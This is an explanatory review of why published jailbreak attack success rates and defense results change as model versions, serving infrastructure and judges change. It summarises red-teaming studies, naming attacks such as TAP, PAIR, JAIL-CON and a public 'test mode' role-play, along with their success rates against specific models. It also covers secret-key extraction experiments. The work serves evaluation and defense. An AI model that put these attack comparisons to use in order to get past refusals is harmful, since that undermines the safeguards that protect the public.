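# Why published jailbreak and defense results decay as model versions change

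## What an attack success rate measures and how it can change

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, including requests for weapon instructions or help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the forbidden answer anyway. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, some translate or encode it, and some append a string of characters that a search algorithm has found. Researchers publish many jailbreaks, as well as defenses against them. A defense may be further training, an extra standing instruction to the model, or an external safeguard, which is a filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs.

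Jailbreak and defense papers both rely on the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests on which the attack counts as a success. Attack papers report a high ASR, while defense papers report how much the defense lowered it. Months later, the same test often gives a different number, or nobody can run it. A published result has decayed when it no longer holds for current systems or can no longer be checked.

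### From a request to a percentage

A hypothetical but typical experiment tests an attack against a commercial model, called the target model, using a list of 100 harmful requests. The team writes a harness, the code that runs the evaluation. For each request, the harness applies the attack to produce a jailbreak prompt, sends the prompt to the target model and stores the answer. It then sends the request and the answer to a judge, which returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 for a failure. The judge returns 1 for 80 of the 100 requests, so the paper reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%.

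Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, built a harness that puts the request list, the running of the attack and the judging behind separate interfaces, so a user can change one without changing the others. It also saves the configuration and a trace for every request. They built it because published robustness estimates go out of date as request lists, harnesses and judging rules drift, which suggests that the model is only one of several things that can change a result.

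The team reaches the target model through an endpoint, the network address and model name through which the provider serves it. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a version that the provider promises to keep fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version so that behavior stays consistent. The name may instead be an alias, which the provider may point at a newer version. Google, for instance, swaps the model behind its "latest" names with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email, while its "stable" models "usually don't change".

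An alias is easy to mistake for a snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the undated name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6, also undated, is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* uses the word "snapshot" for chat-latest, which the company updated in June and August 2026 to match the model then running in ChatGPT. A paper that names its target only as "chat-latest" identifies the model only if it also gives the test date.

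The judge may be a person but is usually software, and that software can work in quite different ways. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used three kinds. Their keyword matcher looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts any answer without them as a success. Their classifier, a small model trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gives each answer a risk score and counts scores above 0.5 as successes. The third judge is a language model with written instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores the sum of the two ratings, minus 2, divided by 8. The score must be above 0.5 to count as a success, so an answer rated 4 and 3 passes with 0.625, but one rated 3 and 3 fails with exactly 0.5.

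With these parts in place the statistic is an average:

ASR = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

N is the number of requests, and vᵢ is the verdict on request i. Many attacks get several tries at each request. In the form Nguyen and colleagues use, vᵢ is 1 if the judge accepts at least one of up to K answers to request i, and 0 otherwise. The rate therefore counts requests, not answers. An attack that succeeds once in 25 tries on every request has an ASR of 100%, the same as an attack that succeeds on every try. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the name misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, when the rate is the fraction of the attacker's goals that were met.

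A defense result is the difference between two such rates, one with the defense and one without. Some benchmarks also subtract a baseline, since a model may answer a few of the requests without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sends every request to each system twice, once plain and once as a jailbreak, and reports how much the share of safe answers falls. Anything that changes either rate can change the difference between them.

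### The five components

For a given list of requests, the ASR depends on the model, the service around it, the attack, the number of attempts and the judge. Change any of them and the average can move while the others stay put. (The list matters too, of course, but a team that checks an old result can usually reuse it.)

Changes to the model and changes to the service are the hardest to tell apart from outside, because the harness receives only the final answer. The model is the weights, the numbers produced by training, and the service is everything between those weights and the user. Anthropic makes the same distinction. It says the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behavior. Those differences may be minor for most customers, but a jailbreak has to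 get past the safety classifiers, so a small adjustment to them could affect an attack success rate more than anything else a customer measures. Providers announce some service changes. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking the software that runs it, without changing the weights. Changes that providers don't announce are called silent updates.

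Even with a downloaded model, two teams can load identical weights and test different targets, because each team supplies the service around the model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists choices that researchers often leave out of their papers and that can affect the rate: the chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's), the system message that precedes the conversation, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

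An attack's name also doesn't fully specify what was tested. Most attacks have settings, such as the number of conversation rounds or of worked examples in the prompt, and an ASR applies to the attack with the particular settings used. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that papers commonly report only a few of the possible combinations, even though the ASR varies substantially across them. Attacks can also be static or adaptive. In a static attack, researchers fix the prompts in advance and reuse them on every target, while in an adaptive attack they redesign or re-optimize the attack for the particular model or defense. If a static attack fails on a new model, that shows only that those prompts fail there, and an adaptive version might still succeed.

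K in the formula is the number of attempts. With everything else equal, a larger K can raise the rate but cannot lower it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge that a study uses from the true criterion of success, which is the verdict an ideal expert would give. Readers care about the ideal expert's verdict, but nobody can observe it directly, so the study averages the judge's verdicts instead.

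These components can affect one another. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a jailbreaking method uses a system, a set of requests and a judge to construct its prompts, and any of these may differ from the one used in the final test. In PAIR, for example, one of the attacks in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, one language model rewrites the prompt, another scores each round, and the search stops early if it succeeds. An attack can therefore still use an old model and an old judge long after researchers have switched to a newer target. Replacing the judge in such an experiment may change both the answers the target produces and how they are scored.

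### Four events that people call decay

If the harness worked, it will always be true that 80 of the 100 answers in the example passed that judge on that day. But readers want to use that 80% to draw conclusions about other requests, or about the model that people use now. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability of success, and they treat a claim that one attack beats another, or that one system is safer, as a claim about those probabilities. Conclusions drawn from the observed rate can fail in four ways, some of which reflect worse on the original paper than others.

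A reported attack success rate (ASR) may fail to reproduce under the same settings. A matched-setting reproduction tests this by keeping the original target, requests, attack settings and judge as far as possible. Fang and colleagues take one main result from each paper, match its settings, run their own implementation and subtract the reported ASR from the new one. A number that fails this test has not, strictly speaking, decayed, because it may never have been right. Fang and colleagues treat their gaps as estimates because papers omit details of sampling and retries, and hosted models can answer the same prompt differently. A shortfall may come from a setting the second team could not match.

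An attack success rate can also change because the target has changed, even if the original measurement was correct. A new model may have replaced the old one, an alias may now point to a different model, or the provider may have put a stricter filter in front of the same weights. The old result is still true of the old target. If the developer fixed the vulnerability after reading the paper, the lower rate is a sign that the paper had its intended effect.

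A third possibility is that the scoring has changed. If researchers replace keyword matching with a stricter judge, the attack success rate falls even though the target model gives the same answers and is no safer. Re-judging, which means scoring the stored answers with a different judge without querying the target again, isolates this change.

The last event, loss of access to the model, leaves no new number because nobody can run the test any more. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page defines a shutdown as the point at which a model is no longer accessible, and it set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 and the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, among others. Open weights offer partial protection. Maple and colleagues selected ten open-weight systems through a hosting company, Together AI, but lost two when the company changed its catalog shortly afterwards. Those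 weights may well still exist, but the evaluation went ahead with eight systems. A result that nobody can rerun is neither confirmed nor refuted, so it would be wrong to count it with the results that failed.

In practice, reports do not separate these events. Maple and colleagues report that they could not reproduce some of the originally published ASRs, and they offer several reasons. One is a difference in scoring, since studies disagree on whether success means that the model did not refuse, that it made a real attempt to answer, or that the answer fulfilled the harmful purpose. Another is a change of target, since the original papers tested older models, which may have been more susceptible. A third combines a change of target with a static attack, since some attacks had been optimized against one model family and did not carry over to others. All of these reasons are plausible, and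 none of them means that the original measurements were bad, though a reader who sees only "could not reproduce" would probably conclude that they were.

### Splitting a fall from 80% to 20%

When the model and the judge both change, one can try to estimate how much of the drop in ASR is due to each. Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 80%. Two years later, a second team sends the same 100 jailbreak prompts, one attempt each, to the provider's current model. The team gets an ASR of 35% when it scores the new outputs with the paper's original judge, and 20% when it scores the same outputs with a newer, stricter judge.

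The attack success rate fell by 60 points in total. Changing only the target lowered it from 80% to 35%, a drop of 45 points, and then changing only the judge lowered it another 15 points to 20%. "Target" here means both the model and the service around it, because the experiment doesn't separate them. If the second team had published only the 20% figure, readers might have credited the provider with the entire 60-point drop.

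The calculation also depends on the original 80% being accurate. Suppose the old snapshot is still available, and rerunning the attack on it with the old judge gives 65%. Then 15 of the 45 points come from a failure to reproduce the original result, and the change of target accounts for the other 30. If the provider has retired the snapshot, nobody can make this check, and the 45 points may include an error of unknown size as well as the ordinary chance variation between runs.

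There is a subtler difficulty, which would remain even if every number were exact. The second team replaced the target first and the judge second. It could have gone the other way and scored the paper's stored outputs with the new judge. Say that this gives 50%:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 80% | 50% |
| New outputs | 35% | 20% |

By this route, the change of judge accounts for 30 points (80 to 50) and the change of target for the other 30 (50 to 20). The judge's share has doubled, although the measurements are the same. Suppose the new judge differs from the old one only in rejecting answers that don't refuse but contain nothing useful. The old model gave 30 such answers and the new model gives 15, so the stricter judge's effect depends on which model's outputs it scores.

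The same problem arises in other fields. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on financial forecasts, notes that replacing inputs one at a time accounts for the whole gap exactly, but that the order can materially alter each input's share. Like *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), it uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order. In the example, the target gets the average of 45 and 30, which is 37.5 points, and the judge gets the average of 15 and 30, which is 22.5, so the shares still add up to 60. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of order, but it does not reveal a true split, because 15 of the 60 points depend on the old target and the old judge together, and the method divides them equally. Where all four cells of the table exist, reporting them gives the reader more information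 than any single split.

Usually not all of these figures are available. The 35% requires a working copy of the old judge, and the 50% requires the old outputs. If the paper's authors kept only one of the two, a later team can calculate one of the splits, but it needs both to see whether the order matters. Authors cannot always keep the judge, because many judges are hosted models that a provider can retire. Keeping outputs is easier, but the authors must store every answer, not only the ones the old judge picked as best. Nguyen and colleagues insist that a fair comparison of judges needs the same saved responses. Even then, if the old judge steered the attack or decided when to stop it, the stored answers are not the ones that a run with the new judge would have produced.

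The five components can be switched from old to new in 120 possible orders, and there are 32 combinations of old and new to measure, half of which need the old model. If neither the paper's outputs nor a working judge is available, the later team has only the two success rates, 80% and 20%, and can't determine how much each component contributed to the 60-point difference.

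## What happens to attack results when a new model replaces the tested one

A drop in attack success rate from an old model to a new one means little if the old figure was wrong. Fang and colleagues checked published figures by reproducing 30 attacks in matched settings. They could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper for the other eight. The target was GPT-4 or GPT-4o in 28 cases. On average, their success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

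The average is close to zero because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Fang and colleagues report a mean absolute gap, which ignores direction, of 5.7 points. (The rates in their results table give 5.9, because three of the differences they list don't match the rates beside them.) Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, but six missed by more than ten. The errors ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it.

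The procedure also corrected shortfalls but not overshoots. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points below its published rate, a coding agent got one extra pass to find and fix the problem, and the team kept the repaired version unless it did worse. Attacks that exceeded their published rates by as much were not rechecked. Six attacks went through repair, and their average shortfall shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without those repairs, the overall mean would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates instead of 0.26 above them. Fixing coding errors is sensible, but an overshoot can also come from an unfaithful copy. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point overshoot partly to stronger retries in the rebuilt version.

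The published rates in this group mostly held on the models that the papers had tested, with a difference of minus 1.5 points. Any single rate may be off by five or ten points, so a change of that size on a new model is weak evidence of a real difference.

### The same 30 attacks on newer models

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models under one harness. Every run used AdvBench, a popular list of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o judged every answer. The attacks' average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o, but only 29.5% on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. It was 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025.

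These figures can be used to roughly separate the effects of target and judge on real attacks. The 30 published rates average 84.0%, and the matched reproductions average 84.3%. When every attack is run in the common harness against GPT-4o, the average falls to 74.5%. That drop of about ten points combines the effects of a new judge, a new request list and, for the 11 attacks that Fang and colleagues had reproduced on a model other than GPT-4o, a new target. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 in the same harness lowers the average by another 45 points. For this set of attacks, the change of target accounts for most of the fall, and reproduction error accounts for almost none of it.

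The 45 points are an average over attacks that fared very differently. Fang and colleagues sort attacks by how they package the request. A contextual wrapper puts it inside a story or role, a formal wrapper writes it as code or a structured document, and obfuscation disguises it so that the model has to reconstruct it. Six of the 30 show the spread:

| Attack | Packaging | Published rate | Matched reproduction | Rate on GPT-5.1 |
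|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Contextual | 41.6% | 42.0% | 0% |
| TAP | Contextual | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| Alphabet Index Mapping | Obfuscation | 94.0% | 88.0% | 0% |
| AIR | Formal | 95.0% | 100.0% | 78% |
| JAIL-CON, variant CVT | Obfuscation | 79.0% | 78.1% | 90% |
| JAIL-CON, variant CIT | Obfuscation | 92.0% | 90.6% | 94% |

The last column uses the common judge, and for AIR and JAIL-CON also a different request list, so JAIL-CON's rise from 78.1% to 90% isn't evidence that GPT-5.1 is weaker than GPT-4o. But it would be hard to argue that JAIL-CON has decayed. Six other attacks, including the first three in the table, scored zero on GPT-5.1, and the 29.5% average is far from most of the individual results.

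GPT-OSS-120B has similar gaps, though attacks generally succeed less often on it. Half of the attacks scored zero and only five reached 20%, yet an obfuscation attack called Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests, and RTS, which presents the request as part of a crime report, succeeded on 51.1%. The two OpenAI models also have different weak spots. Formal wrappers averaged 65.2% on GPT-5.1 but 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants are more vulnerable to attacks that use code and structured documents because they have to handle both well. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

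Recently released models can still have high attack success rates. Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out in 2025, and the 30 attacks had an average success rate of 71.4% on it, nearly as high as on GPT-4o. The attacks became less effective on OpenAI's newer models, but not on all newer models.

The whole comparison is limited because Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its own paper and did not retune it for the new targets. Six of the 30 attacks, including TAP and PAIR, are designed to revise their prompts based on the target's answers. The other 24 are not, although some try several versions and keep one that works. A low success rate for one of these 24 doesn't rule out that a retuned version would succeed.

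### Reruns along a series of versions

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arranged 12 models in order of release, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. This is closer to a succession of versions than ten models from several developers. They wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories, and applied 11 attacks to each question. A single small language model, which they had trained for the purpose, scored all the answers. Only three of their attacks are also among the 30 that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, so this is largely a separate sample.

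Success rates fell for newer models, most clearly within each family. The trend wasn't perfectly smooth, because small models sometimes had lower rates than large ones when they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak prompt and went off topic. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model is both willing and able to answer. Newer models are usually more able, so the fall in success rates, if anything, understates how much less willing they have become.

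However, a flaw in the design would bias the results in the opposite direction. To save money and treat all targets alike, Huang and colleagues generated the jailbreak prompts with one of two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, and then sent the same prompts to every target. PAIR, for instance, revised its prompts against only one model. This turns adaptive attacks into static ones, which would make newer models look safer than they are against an attacker who runs the attack afresh on them.

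Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the same 24 jailbreak prompts on snapshots of GPT-3.5 from March, June and November 2023. People had written the prompts by hand and shared them online. Takemoto combined each prompt with each of 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and counted a success for a question if any of the 24 prompts worked. The success rate fell from 77.2% on the March snapshot to 66.1% on the June one and 51.3% on the November one.

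Takemoto also tested a simple attack that has the target model itself reword the question, with up to 25 attempts. The rewording starts anew on each snapshot, so the attack adapts to each model. Its success rate stayed above 80% on all three snapshots, with no decline that Takemoto could detect over eight months, while the fixed prompts lost a third of their effect.

The 51.3% overstates the effect of the jailbreaks, because the November snapshot answered 34.4% of the questions at least once in 25 tries without one. (The list includes requests for legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model often did not refuse.) The handwritten prompts therefore added only about 17 points. On the GPT-4 preview from the same month, they lowered the share of questions answered from 46.9% to 35.4%. Takemoto's explanation is that many of these prompts were written for GPT-3.5. Presumably a model can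 also recognize an outdated jailbreak and refuse a question that it would otherwise have answered.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with strings of characters that a search algorithm called GCG had produced without querying the GPT models. They report that the success rate "on GPT models" dropped to about 5% after they released the prompts, and they think safety patches were the likely cause. The first version of the paper gave starting rates of 34% for GPT-3.5 and 1% for GPT-4, so the drop to 5% can only have happened on GPT-3.5.

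A later version of the paper repeats the claim but with different figures. Its breakdown by source implies starting rates of about 47% and 4%, and it gives the test date as June 5, 2024, instead of March 18. Neither version makes clear whether the date refers to the original test or the retest. The finding is therefore limited to one attack on one model and a fall of roughly 30 to 40 points. The GPT-3.5 target was also a dated snapshot, which OpenAI is supposed to keep fixed, so this isn't really a case of a new model replacing an old one. If the rate did fall within weeks, something changed while the model's name stayed the same.

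### Results that carried over or got worse

The clearest example of an attack that survived a version change involves the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested the company's V4-Pro model for the research organization FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request they made directly, including requests about chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, a role-play in which the model is supposedly in an unrestricted test mode. They report that it worked on V4-Pro without modification, with a 100% success rate.

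The jailbreak had a 100% success rate on V4-Pro. Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or the jailbreak's success rate on V3.2, so their results can't show whether V4-Pro is even slightly harder to attack than its predecessor, but at 100% that hardly matters. Because the jailbreak was public and static, it was among the easiest for a developer to find and train against, and DeepSeek either didn't try or failed. Two further attacks, which the team developed in under three hours each, reached 99.6%.

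Low attack success rates can go out of date as well. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of five judge models from five companies reviewed every apparent success, and at least four had to agree. The attack success rate fell from 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.72% on its successor, Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% on the next release, Fable 5.1.

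Some of Franco's test campaigns were incomplete, but they don't enter into these three figures. A software bug stopped the PAIR campaign against Fable 5 after 27 of 55 subcategories, and Franco dropped PAIR for Fable 5.1 because of the cost. The comparison uses only the two attacks that ran in full on every model. One is TAP, which searches through many rewritten prompts and uses the target's answers as a guide. The other is PAP, which rewrites the request once in persuasive language and never looks at the answer. Split up, the results for the two Fable models are:

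| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (search) | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP (one persuasive rewrite) | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any response | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, attempts with a response only | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, attempts with a response only | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 returned nothing to almost half of the attempts, and an empty response can't count as harmful. Once Franco removed the empty responses, the two models looked fairly similar under TAP but not under PAP. Lenient judging doesn't explain the difference either, since the ratio between the two models grows from 2.2 when one judge's vote is enough to 5.0 when all five must agree.

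The larger worry is that the attacking model changed too. Both attacks need a language model to write the prompts. Franco used Qwen3-32B against Fable 5 and, some months later, the newer Qwen3.8-27B against Fable 5.1, each in a version stripped of its refusals. For TAP, the model that scored the prompts along the way also changed. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised both attacks' success rates about equally, whereas the gap under TAP, among attempts with a response, is "exactly zero". But the paper's own table gives 9.74% and 12.07%, a gap of 2.33 percentage points. One might also expect a better prompt writer to help PAP most, since PAP gets a single try.

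Still, the success rate under PAP rose eighteenfold, which is a lot to attribute to an attacker that writes better prompts. A stronger attacker also can't explain why the success rate on child-safety requests under TAP fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Franco defends the direction of the overall change but not its size, which seems right. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done so. Until then, it would be unwise to quote 2.72% for any model other than Fable 5.

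### Why the rates fall

An attack can become less effective on a new model for several reasons. The developer may have patched that particular attack, trained the new model to refuse more reliably in general, or improved the external safeguards. The attack may also have been tuned to an older model and transfer poorly to the new one. More than one of these explanations may apply. Most of the experiments above change everything about the target at once, so they can't separate the causes, but a few comparisons help narrow them down.

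Poor fit explains the GPT-3.5 results very well. The fixed prompts lost ground from one snapshot to the next while freshly generated ones did not, so the later snapshots had become resistant to those prompts and not to jailbreaks as such. The huge gap between fixed and adaptive attacks persists in 2026. Franco applied six static disguises, such as encodings, ciphers and stock role-plays, to every request, and got 80 successes in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if each of the 80 had fallen on a different request, that would be only about 1% of the list, against 8.52% for TAP on the same model. (TAP does get many more prompts per request, which accounts for some of the difference.)

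Poor fit between the attacks and the model can't be the main reason for the low success rates on GPT-5.1. Fang and colleagues matched none of the 30 attacks to Qwen3-14B, yet the attacks averaged 71.4% on it. If poor fit were the main reason, the six attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target should also have had higher success rates on GPT-5.1 than the other 24. Those six averaged 71.5% on GPT-4 but only 26.8% on GPT-5.1, compared with about 30% for the others.

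Five of those six attacks use contextual wrappers, so they may have failed because of the wrappers rather than the search method. Revising a prompt within a fixed strategy is also a weak form of adaptation. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues had anyone redesign an attack for the newer model, as a serious attacker would, so their rates on new models are best read as minimums.

It is harder to tell from a success rate whether developers patched individual attacks or trained more broadly. Chao and colleagues suspected a patch when a very popular handwritten prompt, known as "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, but on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. But the prompt also scored zero on Llama-2, which Meta had trained on jailbreak prompts in general, so broader training could also explain the GPT results.

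Release dates help show whether a model resists an attack because of a patch or because of broad training. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025 and can't alter copies that people have already downloaded. The JAIL-CON paper appeared that October, and the paper on EquaCode, a formal wrapper built from equations and code, appeared in December. OpenAI therefore couldn't have patched the model in response to either paper, but the CIT variant of JAIL-CON scored only 0% on it and EquaCode 2%. The model probably didn't resist because it was unable to follow the attacks, since the same JAIL-CON variant succeeded every time on the much smaller Qwen3-14B. Mousetrap, which was published in February 2025, six months before the weights, scored 82%. For this model, at least, whether OpenAI could have known about an attack is a poor predictor of whether it works. That favors broad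 training over patching as the explanation, though OpenAI may have known of similar attacks before the papers appeared.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 a month after the JAIL-CON paper. The JAIL-CON variant that failed completely on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1. So OpenAI either didn't carry over whatever protected the open model or gave it up for some other benefit.

Some attack papers now include a retest on a newer model after disclosure. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, November 2026), which covers GPT-5.6 Sol, is one example. Such a retest could detect patching most clearly if the researchers also tried an unpublished attack of the same class on both the old and new models. If only the disclosed attack stopped working, the developer had probably patched it, and if both attacks stopped working, the improvement was broader.

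Open-weight models offer the best evidence about the role of external safeguards, since anyone can run them without the developer's filters. The 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B probably reflects the weights themselves, unless a hosting company had put a filter in front of them. The same is true of the decline that Huang and colleagues saw within the Llama family. So a large fall doesn't require external safeguards, although they may well contribute on commercial services. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a GPT-5.1 refusal came from the model or from a classifier.

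The empty responses from Fable 5 may have come from a filter. A model that declines a request normally writes a sentence or two explaining why, while a filter may cut off the reply altogether. If a filter was responsible, some of the change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is in the service rather than the model. Franco treats the empty responses as the model declining to engage, but the data are consistent with both explanations.

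### How many published attacks still work

The number of attacks that still work depends on the model. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, 24 worked on at least one request on GPT-5.1. On GPT-OSS-120B, 15 did, and only five of those reached a 20% success rate. All 30 reached 50% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but results on that model now matter to few people.

Fang and colleagues also report that 20 of the 30 attacks reached at least 50% on six or more of their ten models. Six of the ten models came out before 2025, so an attack can meet this standard without working on any of the newer ones, and the result doesn't show that the attacks are durable.

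TAP has been tested in more of these studies than most attacks. Its published success rate on GPT-4o was 94%, and the matched reproduction got 86%. On GPT-5.1 it scored zero. Franco's version, which used different requests and a stricter panel of judges, got 8.52% on Opus 4.8, 5.02% on Fable 5 and 8.75% on Fable 5.1. These results aren't directly comparable, because the requests, the judges and the model that writes the prompts all changed across the tests. Even so, the zero on GPT-5.1 probably doesn't mean that TAP has stopped working, and the 94% figure is probably now useful only for GPT-4o.

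These results don't establish a general survival rate for jailbreaks. Fang and colleagues included only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench's list, and left out attacks that use images or need access to the model's weights. Struppek and colleagues reported on one public jailbreak, with no evidence that it was typical. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that worked well on the models available at the time, so we should expect some decline on the next model even if it is no safer. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and we can't assume that the 29.5% for GPT-5.1 holds for them, just as 74.5% did not hold for GPT-5.1.

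## Undisclosed changes behind an unchanged model name

An attack success rate can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. This is harder to notice than a switch to a differently named model, because the team that reruns the attack thinks it is testing the original target. The drop that Chao and colleagues reported in 2024 on a dated GPT-3.5 snapshot may be an example.

### What can change

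The simplest case is an alias that moves to a newer model. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested how much attack success can differ between snapshots that share a general name. They gave each model a secret key, told it not to reveal the key, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of prompt attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time on the January 2024 snapshot. Of the 72 papers on language models and security that they reviewed, 53 did not identify their models precisely, and none of those 53 discussed the problem.

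A provider can also change a model's weights without changing its name, either by training it further or by quantizing it to save money. Evertz and colleagues ran the same key game on open models at several levels of precision. CodeLlama 7B, as packaged by Ollama, leaked the key in 18.21% of attempts without quantization, 15.49% at 4 bits and 69.52% at 2 bits. Llama 2 7B from the same source leaked it less often at 2 bits (1.61%) than without quantization (6.14%), so there is no simple correction for quantization. The number of bits isn't enough to identify the target either, since another packager's 4-bit version of CodeLlama 7B leaked the key in 58.16% of attempts, almost four times as often as Ollama's.

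A provider can edit the system prompt or the default decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word, without changing the model's weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports three incidents in 2025 in which an altered system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X. It also cites bugs in Anthropic's serving infrastructure that year, which affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Anthropic did not intend that change, so a policy of announcing changes would not have caught it.

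Inference software, the program that runs the weights, can also affect results. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five popular programs with a reference version, keeping weights, prompts, decoding settings and hardware fixed. The attack success rate on JailbreakBench varied by 8.9 points for a small DeepSeek reasoning model, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks throughout. They traced some of the largest differences on ordinary benchmarks to hidden defaults. Ollama, for instance, penalizes repeated words by default, and turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score on a math test by 11.67 points. They didn't repeat this analysis for jailbreaks, so the 8.9-point variation may have causes other than hidden defaults.

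Finally, the provider can update only an external safeguard. Of these changes, this is the most natural response to a published jailbreak and the hardest for the methods below to detect.

### Log-probability tracking, step by step

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the natural logarithms of the highest probabilities with the text. A small change to the weights often shifts these numbers without changing the text.

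Unfortunately, the numbers also fluctuate when nothing has changed. Servers process requests in batches of varying size and on different machines, which leads to small rounding differences. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore treat each returned value as a random draw and compare averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with log probabilities. Providers that support this return the top 5 to 20 tokens.
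2. Repeat the request N times, and N times again in a later period.
3. For each token that appears in any reply, calculate its mean log probability in each period. If a token is missing from a reply, fill in the lowest value in that reply, since the true value can't be higher.
4. Average the absolute differences between the two sets of means.

With n tokens, and with aᵢ and bᵢ as the means for token i in the two periods, the last step is:

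S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

A made-up example with two tokens and three replies per period shows how it works:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| First period | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −1.15, −1.20, −1.25 |
| Mean | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Second period | −0.68, −0.70, −0.72 | −0.85, −0.90, −0.95 |
| Mean | −0.70 | −0.90 |

The means differ by 0.20 for token A and 0.30 for token B, so S is 0.25. Token A's probability fell from about 61% to 50%, and token B's rose from about 30% to 41%.

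A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce an S this large. If nothing had changed, the assignment of replies to periods would be arbitrary, so the test recalculates S for all 20 ways of splitting the six replies into two groups of three. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.25, and no other exceeds 0.11. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

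That misses the usual cutoff of 0.05, but only because three replies per period can never give a p-value below 0.10. With ten per period, which Chauvin and colleagues used in their laboratory tests, there are 184,756 splits, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001. (At that size it is easier to sample splits at random than to go through them all.)

Those tests used 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning them, adding noise to the weights or deleting some of the weights. Each detection method was scored by AUC, which here is the chance that the method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing. Log-probability tracking got 0.915, repeatedly giving the model an algebra quiz got 0.878, and model equality testing, which compares batches of text, got 0.670. The confidence intervals for tracking and the quiz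 overlap, so it is uncertain whether tracking is more accurate. But tracking is much cheaper. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year with tracking, $332 with the quiz and $146 with model equality testing.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

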